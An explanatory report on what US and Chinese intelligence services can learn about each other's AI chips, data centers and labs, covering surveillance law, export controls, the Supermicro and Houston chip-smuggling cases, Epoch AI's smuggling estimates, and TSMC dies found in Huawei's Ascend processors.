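# What American and Chinese Intelligence Can See of Each Other's AI Chips, Data Centers and Labs

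## What there is to see, and how states look

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI systems, and each has intelligence services trying to find out what the other is building. These services look at specialized AI chips, the data centers that house them, and the companies and people who use that computing power to make AI models. The practical question is, if the two governments agreed to limit AI, or if one accused the other of breaking a limit, how much could each know without taking the other's word?

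*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how Washington and Beijing could check each other's compliance with a bilateral AI deal. It concludes that this could probably work, but only if the monitored country let inspectors count chips and install cameras in data centers, or accepted chips that report their own location. Most of the technical methods it describes still needed years of development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists methods a country could use without permission: observing from above, encouraging insiders to talk, measuring electricity use, studying customs records and tracing payments. Arms controllers call these national technical means. Intelligence services use similar methods, but in secret and against a target that is trying to hide. A service's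 reach is what it can learn about a target, how soon, and with what confidence.

### A unit for computing power

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that came out in 2022. Analysts usually convert using total processing performance (TPP), a measure from the US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it does per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for Chinese customers, has a TPP of 2,368 and so counts as 0.15 of an H100.

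A US rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP. That is the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which took the figure from TechCrunch. TPP measures only arithmetic, so it rates the two chips equally even though the H200 has far more memory and runs large models faster.

### What is exposed and what is hidden

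Chips are easiest to track during manufacturing. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips, and a handful of factories in China make most of Huawei's. Scher and Thiergart argue that a monitor should follow chips and not rely on finding secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow, a hidden building may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. American chip numbers are easier to estimate than Chinese ones. Nvidia reports its sales to shareholders every quarter, and an analyst in Beijing can get a fair idea of the numbers from those reports. Huawei has no publicly traded shares and discloses much less, so an analyst in Washington has to start from the machines that Chinese factories have bought and then guess the yield, the share of chips that work.

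A chip in transit leaves a paper trail of invoices, customs entries, bank transfers and serial numbers. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments look for imports into a region that far exceed what its known data centers need. But chips are small. Those 750 chips fit into 94 eight-chip servers of roughly 130 kilograms each, which one truck can carry. Shell companies break the paper trail, and a country that makes its own chips or uses older ones does not appear in the customs data.

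Large data centers are harder to hide. They need land, a grid connection and cooling, and they give off heat that infrared sensors can detect. Their electricity use also gives a rough estimate of the computing done, though Wasil and colleagues think it may be good enough to detect only large violations. They list ways to evade detection, including building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, and putting the data center inside a power plant. Staying small may work as well as any of these. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 100,000 chips draw about 140 megawatts, the load of a small city. The 750 chips draw about one megawatt, which an outside observer could mistake for the load of an office block. A picture of the roof also doesn't show whose jobs run inside or what they compute.

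A lab's research is almost invisible from outside because it consists of code, files, conversations and what people remember. The most valuable files are the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model. Companies publish some papers and sell access to their models, so a rival can test a released system as much as it likes. An outsider learns about unreleased models when someone copies a file or talks.

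Leaders' intentions are the hardest thing to observe. A government's plan to keep or break a promise exists only in people's minds, conversations and messages, and it can change overnight. Satellites can't detect it, but an intercepted conversation or a source in the room might reveal it. An AI agreement would depend heavily on intentions, because a data center that does permitted work today can use the same chips to start a forbidden training run tomorrow.

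### Ways of collecting

Intelligence officers sort information by how they got it. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and electronic signals, such as a chip broker's email. Cyber intrusion is unauthorized entry into a computer network to read or copy files or disrupt operations, as when a hacker logs in to a lab's file server with a stolen password. Human intelligence comes from people, such as recruited agents, defectors and contacts. For example, a purchasing manager might tell a foreign officer what her employer has ordered.

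Supply-chain intelligence comes from the making, sale, shipping and servicing of equipment, or from devices placed in it. For example, an investigator might hide a tracker in a crate of servers. Open-source intelligence comes from public material such as permits, tenders, company filings and commercial satellite images. For example, someone might find a county's approval for a new substation and then look up the site on a satellite map.

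An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organization who takes or passes on its secrets. Insiders may be agents of a foreign intelligence service or may just want a better job, and the theft looks much the same to the employer either way.

These methods differ in how freely a government can show others the result. It can show a commercial satellite image at a negotiation, but usually not an intercepted phone call, because that would let the other side work out which line to stop using. A government may therefore be quite sure of something without having evidence it is willing to show.

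### American agencies and Section 702

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals and breaks into foreign networks. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) looks for foreign spies in the United States and can arrest them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the chip export rules. BIS is not a spy agency, but it learns from license applications who wants which chips, and where.

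The best-documented American power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad through American communications companies without individual warrants. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send a special court the categories of information they want and the procedures they will follow. If the court approves, an NSA or FBI analyst picks a foreigner outside the United States, writes down the facts that make that person a likely source of such information, and enters a "selector", typically an email address or phone number. The company that runs the service must then help the government collect the communications. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2026) estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.

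ODNI lists four topics that the court has approved so far: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and drugs. Neither AI nor chips has a category of its own. A Chinese AI lab would presumably have to qualify as an entity related to a foreign government.

Section 702 is less useful inside China, where the authorities block Gmail and many other American services. If a scientist in Hangzhou writes only on Chinese apps, American providers have no messages to hand over. A broker who buys servers in Southeast Asia and uses an American email account is a far better target, and US agencies reportedly used the law against an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

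Congress let Section 702 of FISA expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), orders already in effect run until their own expiry dates, and lawmakers have said that the FISA court approved a one-year authorization in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, puts the end date at 17 March 2027, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has testified that the lapse caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which cites The Intercept. He worried that internet companies might start to refuse to cooperate. Congress is mostly arguing over whether agents should need a warrant to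 search the collected data for information about Americans, which has little to do with Chinese targets.

If Congress never renews Section 702, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI counted 606 targets under such orders in 2025, compared with 349,823 under Section 702, which gives some idea of the loss. A private smuggler with no link to the Chinese state would be hard to target under the stricter test. The government has said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026), though that figure comes from officials who want the law back. The NSA's interception outside the United States under Executive Order 12333 would continue either way.

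### Chinese agencies and the duty to help

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), founded in 1983, is China's main civilian intelligence service and combines much of the work that the United States divides between the CIA and the FBI. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) describes a central office with provincial departments and city bureaus under it, and says the provincial departments also run their own operations, such as the Jiangsu department's targeting of American aerospace technology. Tromblay, a former US intelligence analyst, writes from an American perspective and advocates tougher countermeasures.

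The Chinese military has its own hackers. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of the army's Unit 61398 with stealing trade secrets. Since 2024 the military's cyber units have belonged to a Cyberspace Force. By American accounts, private contractors also do some of the hacking. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at the request of the United States, over allegations that he took hacking orders from the MSS's Shanghai bureau while working for a Shanghai company.

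The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data, is more like BIS. It works under laws such as the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), and it can summon a foreign supplier to explain its products.

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. According to China Justice Observer, a legal website, the law lets state security, police and military intelligence operate inside and outside China.

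China's powers at home are more concrete. The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lets officers with the approval of a city-level state security chief examine a company's electronic equipment (Article 25), obtain its documents and data (Article 26) and search its premises (Article 28). No judge is involved. Article 41 requires telecom operators, internet providers and couriers to help with espionage investigations. The United States can also compel companies to help, and a provider that defies a Section 702 directive can be held in contempt of court. But an American court reviews the Section 702 program every year, and the public can eventually read at least part of its decision.

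The Chinese law also protects Chinese targets from foreign observation. Article 4 extends espionage beyond state secrets to any "document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". A consultant in Shanghai who collects data center tenders for a foreign client cannot be sure what that covers. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) has warned of legal risks for foreign companies, journalists, academics and researchers. The MSS rejected such fears in October 2023. Global Times' *National security authorities refute speculations* (2023) reported the ministry's claim that the law is aimed at a very small number of criminal acts. Both may be right, because even a few arrests can make researchers more careful, which makes open-source work on China harder.

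### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

Export controls are US rules that forbid or license the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. They give American agencies a reason to follow chips and Chinese buyers a reason to hide them. The usual way round them is diversion: sending legally bought chips on to a buyer or country that the license did not cover. The main steps so far:

- October 2022: BIS imposes the first broad controls on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
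- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits to catch slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under them, and widens the license requirement to some 40 countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covers the weights of some models.
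- April 2025: BIS requires a license for the H20. It begins granting licenses in August.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS starts to judge applications to sell chips of the H200's class to China case by case, where it had presumed refusal.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that sales to a company with a Chinese parent need a license wherever the company is. Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relates.
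- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

Remote access lets a Chinese company rent computing power from a data center abroad, for example in Malaysia, without importing anything. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center, or a group of linked ones, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered buyers.

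Exporters and data center operators must now investigate who owns their customers. This produces records, many of them outside China, that interest intelligence services because they cover a kind of use customs officers never see. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the seller's "knowledge", so it is harder to enforce against a seller who has not found out where the chips are going, or who can plausibly pretend not to know.

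### What the public record leaves out

Most of what is public about this contest came out because something went wrong, such as an agent getting caught, a hacker leaving traces or a document leaking. Successful operations tend to stay secret, sometimes permanently.

An episode Tromblay recounts shows how misleading the record can be. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye counted 60 break-ins by Chinese-backed groups in early 2013 but fewer than ten by mid-2016. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations cautioned that the drop might reflect stealthier hacking rather than compliance. The public heard about one campaign only in 2021, when US prosecutors charged people connected with the MSS's Hainan department. The prosecutors said it had run from 2011 to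 2018, which means it continued for three years after the agreement.

The US government also publishes more about spying than China's does. The Justice Department brings its cases in open court, and ODNI releases an annual count of surveillance targets. China has no public equivalent of that count and usually tries espionage cases behind closed doors. This is part of why a tally of known cases shows many Chinese operations and few American ones. The tally also depends on how much effort the US puts into finding cases. The FBI had shifted about a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement by October 2025, according to figures that Tromblay cites from Senator Mark Warner, and some of them came from counterintelligence. Any drop in prosecutions may therefore be due to fewer people investigating.

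Companies also learn things that their governments may not know. Tromblay calls Huawei a de facto intelligence service because it launched a bonus scheme in 2013 for employees who brought in competitors' secrets. But such a scheme serves Huawei first, and it is not evidence that the MSS ever saw the material. A smuggler who gets 2,000 chips into Shenzhen has no obvious reason to report them to Beijing. Chinese law lets the state demand what a company holds, but showing that it did so in a particular case takes separate evidence. An American server maker may likewise learn from a repair request where a machine ended up before any official does.

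### Grades of evidence

Attribution means establishing who was behind an act and whether a state directed it. State direction is usually harder to establish, and the support for public claims about it varies widely. Most of these claims fall into five grades.

The strongest claims are those proved in court, by a conviction or a guilty plea, though the proof covers only the elements of the crime. In the United States, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. Prosecutors need not show that the government received anything, so the conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding does not prove that China's government did.

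A claim in an indictment has passed a grand jury, which needs only probable cause and does not hear a defense. Many such cases never reach trial because the defendants are in China. None of the five Chinese officers the United States charged in 2014 has stood trial.

A claim is officially asserted when a government makes it without releasing the evidence. It may rest on an excellent intercept or on very little, and outsiders can't tell which. Leaked claims come from documents or anonymous officials. A genuine document may be years out of date, and an official chooses what to pass on and when.

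Unlike the other grades, "denied" can be combined with any of them. Both governments routinely reject accusations of spying, so a blanket denial should barely change anyone's estimate. A denial that includes a checkable detail deserves more attention.

Satellite images and dismantled chips fall outside this scale because other people can repeat the observation. They are good evidence that a building or component exists, but they seldom show who arranged for it to be there.

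## Smuggled servers and the estimate of what goes unseen

Most of what the public knows about smuggled AI chips comes from American criminal cases, because prosecutors have to set out what was smuggled, when and through whom. The largest case is an indictment over servers made by Supermicro. A smaller one in Houston has already ended in a guilty plea. Court cases cover only smugglers who get caught, so analysts have to estimate the rest.

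### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three people connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors charged each of them with conspiring to break the export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. They have not charged Supermicro itself.

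According to the government, Liaw and Chang got executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped the servers through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China, though nobody involved had a license to do so.

Company-1, the middleman, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Headlines often give that total as the amount smuggled, but prosecutors gave a figure for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they were worth at least $510 million. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers the defendants had Company-1 order went on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks AI computing power, therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth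 got there.

Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. In eight-chip servers, the chips would fill roughly a hundred trucks. One in every 20 dollars that Supermicro, the seller, earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the front company, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first alerted investigators. As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, and prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Epoch AI says BIS put a hold on these shipments long before the indictment. If that is right, the government was suspicious well before the case became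 public.

Prosecutors say that Company-1 was also buying more servers than it had room to store or run, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest otherwise. Wasil and colleagues proposed looking for this kind of mismatch by comparing imports with known data centers. About 80,000 chips draw at least 110 megawatts, so a buyer of that many chips without a site of that size would be suspicious.

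Prosecutors say that when Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, the defendants had filled a warehouse with dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. They staged thousands in all. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports from the indictment that Sun supplied photographs and videos of the replicas while one company auditor was off-site, enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker also prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department check in December 2025. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to count chips under an AI agreement, but this case suggests that inspectors would also have to switch the machines on.

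Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. BIS tightened its chip rules that month, and the charges came 29 months later. The $510 million of servers had been gone for ten months when the public learned of them.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. The plea is part of a deal, but nobody has disclosed whether the deal includes cooperation. The plea moves the case against Sun into the strongest grade of evidence. The case against Liaw, who pleaded not guilty on 1 April, is still an allegation. Liaw's trial has been delayed to March 2027 because Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena that could turn up documents useful to the defense, according to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro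 co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang has not appeared in court.

Supermicro says that it is cooperating and that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). But Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that the company had given only limited cooperation to an investigation there, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro disputes this.

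### The Houston guilty plea

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, in what prosecutors called the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Hsu admitted "exporting and attempting to export" at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the local US attorney said agents had stopped about $100 million worth from leaving the country, which leaves about $60 million worth.

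The same figure appears in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by Commerce Department agent Tyler Fox. It says that "Houston Company-1", which matches Hao Global in place, dates and type of chip, bought at least $60 million worth of chips that ended up in mainland China and Hong Kong. Epoch AI counts, from the plea deal, 1,776 chips that probably reached China, which works out at about $34,000 each, a believable price for an H100. So the public can be fairly confident about the size of this flow, which is rare. The flow is only a little over 2% of what Supermicro allegedly sold to its middleman.

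Fox's statement also describes in more detail how investigators found out. It supports a charge against someone else, Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia technology company, and its claims about him are unproven. Around 10 May 2025, agents got information about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later they visited with an undercover officer and saw people putting a fake company's labels on the chips. BIS detained the goods. The owners' side thought the undercover officer had stolen the chips, offered $1 million to get them back, and sent people to inspect them first. An employee of Yuan's company agreed to help the investigators.

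Someone passed on information, and the smugglers then exposed more of the network by trying to recover their goods, so none of this needed a satellite or a wiretap. Fox dates the wider conspiracy from November 2023 at the latest, so it had been running for about 18 months or more before the warehouse visit.

Hsu's company was a shell, and more than $50 million of its funding came from companies and individuals traced to China. Prosecutors established who bought and shipped the chips, but did not say whether any government was involved or what the chips were for.

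### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much smuggling these cases leave out. In April 2026 it published a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

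The first of its two methods starts with a list of publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list has twelve entries, including a college student with six older chips, and totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, for 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Neither case has gone to trial, and the Megaspeed figure rests on journalists' reports that the company had far fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported.

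Epoch AI then marks the list down, because some allegations may be wrong and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Finally it scales up for smuggling that nobody has reported, and this last step matters most. It needs a detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled computing power that has come to public notice. The formula is simple:

total smuggled = amount seen and arrived ÷ detection rate

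Epoch AI assumes a median rate of 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80%, though a note in the same study gives the top of the range as 60%. To illustrate the rate's effect, suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents were seen and did arrive. This figure is not Epoch AI's, but its median results imply something close to it.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled | Never seen |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 190,000 | about 40,000 |
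| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.35 million |

Every row uses the same evidence but assumes a different detection rate. If the top row is right, American investigators and journalists have found most of the trade and could reasonably hope to shut it down. In the bottom row, they have found only a small part of it. Disputes over the known cases change the estimate much less than the assumed detection rate does. Even if all 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents had arrived, a 25% rate would put the total at 1.1 million, still below the bottom row.

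The 25% estimate comes mostly from analogy. Epoch AI looked at estimates that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It judged these crimes closer to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also argues that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment, since one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. The Supermicro case supports that argument. But tax authorities can audit anyone who files a return, while much of the evidence about smuggled chips is in countries where American agents need permission to investigate. Epoch AI acknowledges that the available evidence cannot settle whether the true rate is closer to 10% or 80%.

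Multiplying up from so few cases has another problem. In February 2026, before the Supermicro charges, the listed cases would have added up to half as much computing power, so the same calculation with a fixed 25% detection rate would have given about half the total. A month later the total would have doubled, although no more chips had been smuggled. A huge new case should raise the assumed detection rate as well as the count, but nobody knows by how much. Because two cases dominate the list, the estimate depends heavily on whether a third case of that size has gone undetected.

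The rate is also based only on public information. Some investigations are still secret, and intelligence agencies may know of shipments that will never lead to charges, so the U.S. government's private estimate could be quite different from Epoch AI's.

### Counting sellers inside China

The second method starts with the people who sell smuggled chips in China. Selling them is legal there, so vendors can advertise and reporters can call them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

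Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by what each sells in a year. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It assumes each vendor sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the US blocked Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times reported that one vendor sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Some buyers arrange their own imports without a vendor, so Epoch AI assumes that the visible market handles about 82% of the trade and raises its estimate to cover the rest.

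One estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The method based on diversion cases gives 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The medians are close, but each range spans a factor of nine or ten, and ranges that wide would overlap even if one method were badly off. The evidence isn't completely separate either, since five small cases appear on both lists and some of the chips that the Financial Times traced through the Chinese market may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The agreement makes a total of 50,000 or 5 million look unlikely, but it doesn't help much in deciding between 300,000 and 1 million.

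Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 blends the two results, giving more weight to the diversion cases. Epoch AI explains that averaging two lopsided distributions raises the median and narrows the range, so the bottom of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either original range. Its closeness to the 282,000 in alleged cases is a coincidence. Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but its own diversion figures don't seem to justify that much confidence.

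Two earlier estimates came out lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended their figure to 2025. Epoch AI compares all three in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
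| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Counted in chips, the totals for both years are fairly close, at 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and it counts a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times reporting both support a large share of Blackwells. The three estimates are similar, but they aren't independent confirmations, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its count of vendors on the CNAS method.

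The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as China had obtained legally or made at home by the end of 2025. An American official relying on public information would not know whether smuggling was a minor source of China's AI chips or the main one.

### What enforcement reveals

American cases best expose trade that passes through American sellers. Supermicro had compliance staff who kept records, and the payments from Company-1 went through banks in New York. Exporters must also file an electronic declaration for any shipment that is worth $2,500 or more or needs a license. The smugglers in the Houston investigation declared their chips as adapters. A false declaration doesn't alert anyone when it is filed, but agents can use it as evidence once they know which shipments to look up.

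A broker who buys from a dealer in a third country leaves much less evidence in the United States. Apparent patterns in smuggling, such as the prominence of Supermicro's servers, may therefore partly reflect where American investigators can look.

Investigators usually discover smuggling late. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, called enforcement "largely reactive" in a 2026 report. The committee was arguing for tougher laws and had reason to stress the failures, but the delays in the Supermicro and Houston cases fit its description. Investigators do sometimes act in time. They kept about $100 million worth of chips from leaving in the Houston case, and in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with attempting to order 750 servers, worth $170 million, through front companies in Thailand. Nvidia is working on ways to check where its chips are,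 which might shorten the delay.

The cases rarely reveal who ended up with the chips. The Justice Department says that the Supermicro defendants exchanged encrypted messages about where in China to send the servers, so prosecutors probably know some of the delivery addresses, but they named no customer in their announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies the buyer as Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, which denies receiving the servers.

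The most specific public claim about an end user came from outside the courts. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand banned Blackwell chips. Two months later a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, and that the lab would probably remove technical signs of having used them. The official gave no evidence, but the claim may well rest on intelligence, since the official gave a location and predicted a cover-up.

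China's government could count these chips much more easily than American analysts, who can only place the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The vendors trade openly, the buyers are on Chinese territory, and Chinese officers can demand documents from both. There is no public evidence that Beijing has made such a count.

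## The TSMC chips found inside Huawei's processors

China's supply of AI chips includes smuggled Nvidia chips and the Ascend processors designed by Huawei, a Chinese technology company. The United States has restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, and the rules apply to TSMC in Taiwan because its factories use American technology. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. In October 2024 the public learned that a recent Ascend processor contained TSMC silicon.

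Each of these processors is a package that holds one or more dies, which are single pieces of silicon, with memory beside them. The TSMC silicon was a compute die, which does the arithmetic.

### How it came out

TechInsights, a Canadian laboratory that takes electronics apart and sells its findings, opened at least one Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Its report was not public, so Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) relied on unnamed people who described it. According to The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC then notified the Commerce Department about two weeks before the news broke on 22 October.

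The Information had reported that the department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. Taipei Times (2024) reports that TSMC responded on 18 October by saying it was a law-abiding company. These dates are consistent with an inquiry that began with TSMC's own notice. There is no public sign that American officials were looking into the matter before TechInsights opened the processor.

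Some early coverage gave TSMC more credit. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) reports that TSMC warned the US about a customer's possible attempt to get around the controls, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* says that TSMC had uncovered the plan and refused the work. If TSMC did refuse, it was too late, because Huawei was already selling processors containing the die.

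Suspicion soon fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. The die in the 910B matched one that Sophgo had ordered from TSMC, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made on its 7-nanometer or finer processes to China. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei, along with other Chinese firms that it said were "acting at the behest of Beijing" to build up China's chip industry, according to Taipei Times (2025).

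The evidence that TSMC made the die is much stronger than the public evidence against Sophgo. The Commerce Department has not released its evidence against the company, and no court has heard the case. The department's remark about Beijing describes an industrial policy and does not show that the state arranged this order. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says only that one type of a customer's chip "might have been diverted" to a restricted company.

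### What a teardown establishes

A laboratory obtains a processor and X-rays the package. Technicians then remove the lid and dissolve or grind away the packaging to free the dies. They measure and photograph each die and look for markings. Next they strip it layer by layer, photographing the circuits under a microscope as they go. They also slice through a die and use an electron microscope to measure the spacing of its transistors and wires and the thickness of its layers, and to identify the layers' materials. Each factory has its own manufacturing process, so technicians can compare these results with those from chips whose maker they know. Chips from two factories may match on one measurement but are unlikely to match on dozens.

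Faking this evidence would take an advanced chip factory. Anyone with another 910B and the right equipment can check the result without trusting TechInsights or revealing an intelligence source. But TechInsights sells its full analyses to subscribers, so most people see only a summary.

A further teardown supported the finding. TechInsights (2025) announced that August that it had analyzed the newer Ascend 910C, and Notebookcheck reports that the processor contained TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had examined in October 2024, not a newer one. TSMC had strong reason to deny making the die, but it disputed only how recent it was. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* had earlier said that the 910C had "nothing to do with TSMC".

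A teardown does not reveal how many such dies exist, who ordered them or who knew where they were going. Linking the die to Sophgo required knowledge of TSMC's customer orders.

### How many dies, and what penalty

Lennart Heim of RAND, a research organization, told Reuters that TSMC made nearly three million dies of this design and that they probably ended up with Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number at more than 2.9 million. The Tom's Hardware article gives two million. Congress has also used the higher figure, but lawmakers took their numbers from analysts, so this adds little evidence. The Commerce Department has not published a count.

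The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. On paper, a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, so those chips would amount to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Huawei's actual total is lower because some dies fail in packaging and the company was short of memory for them.

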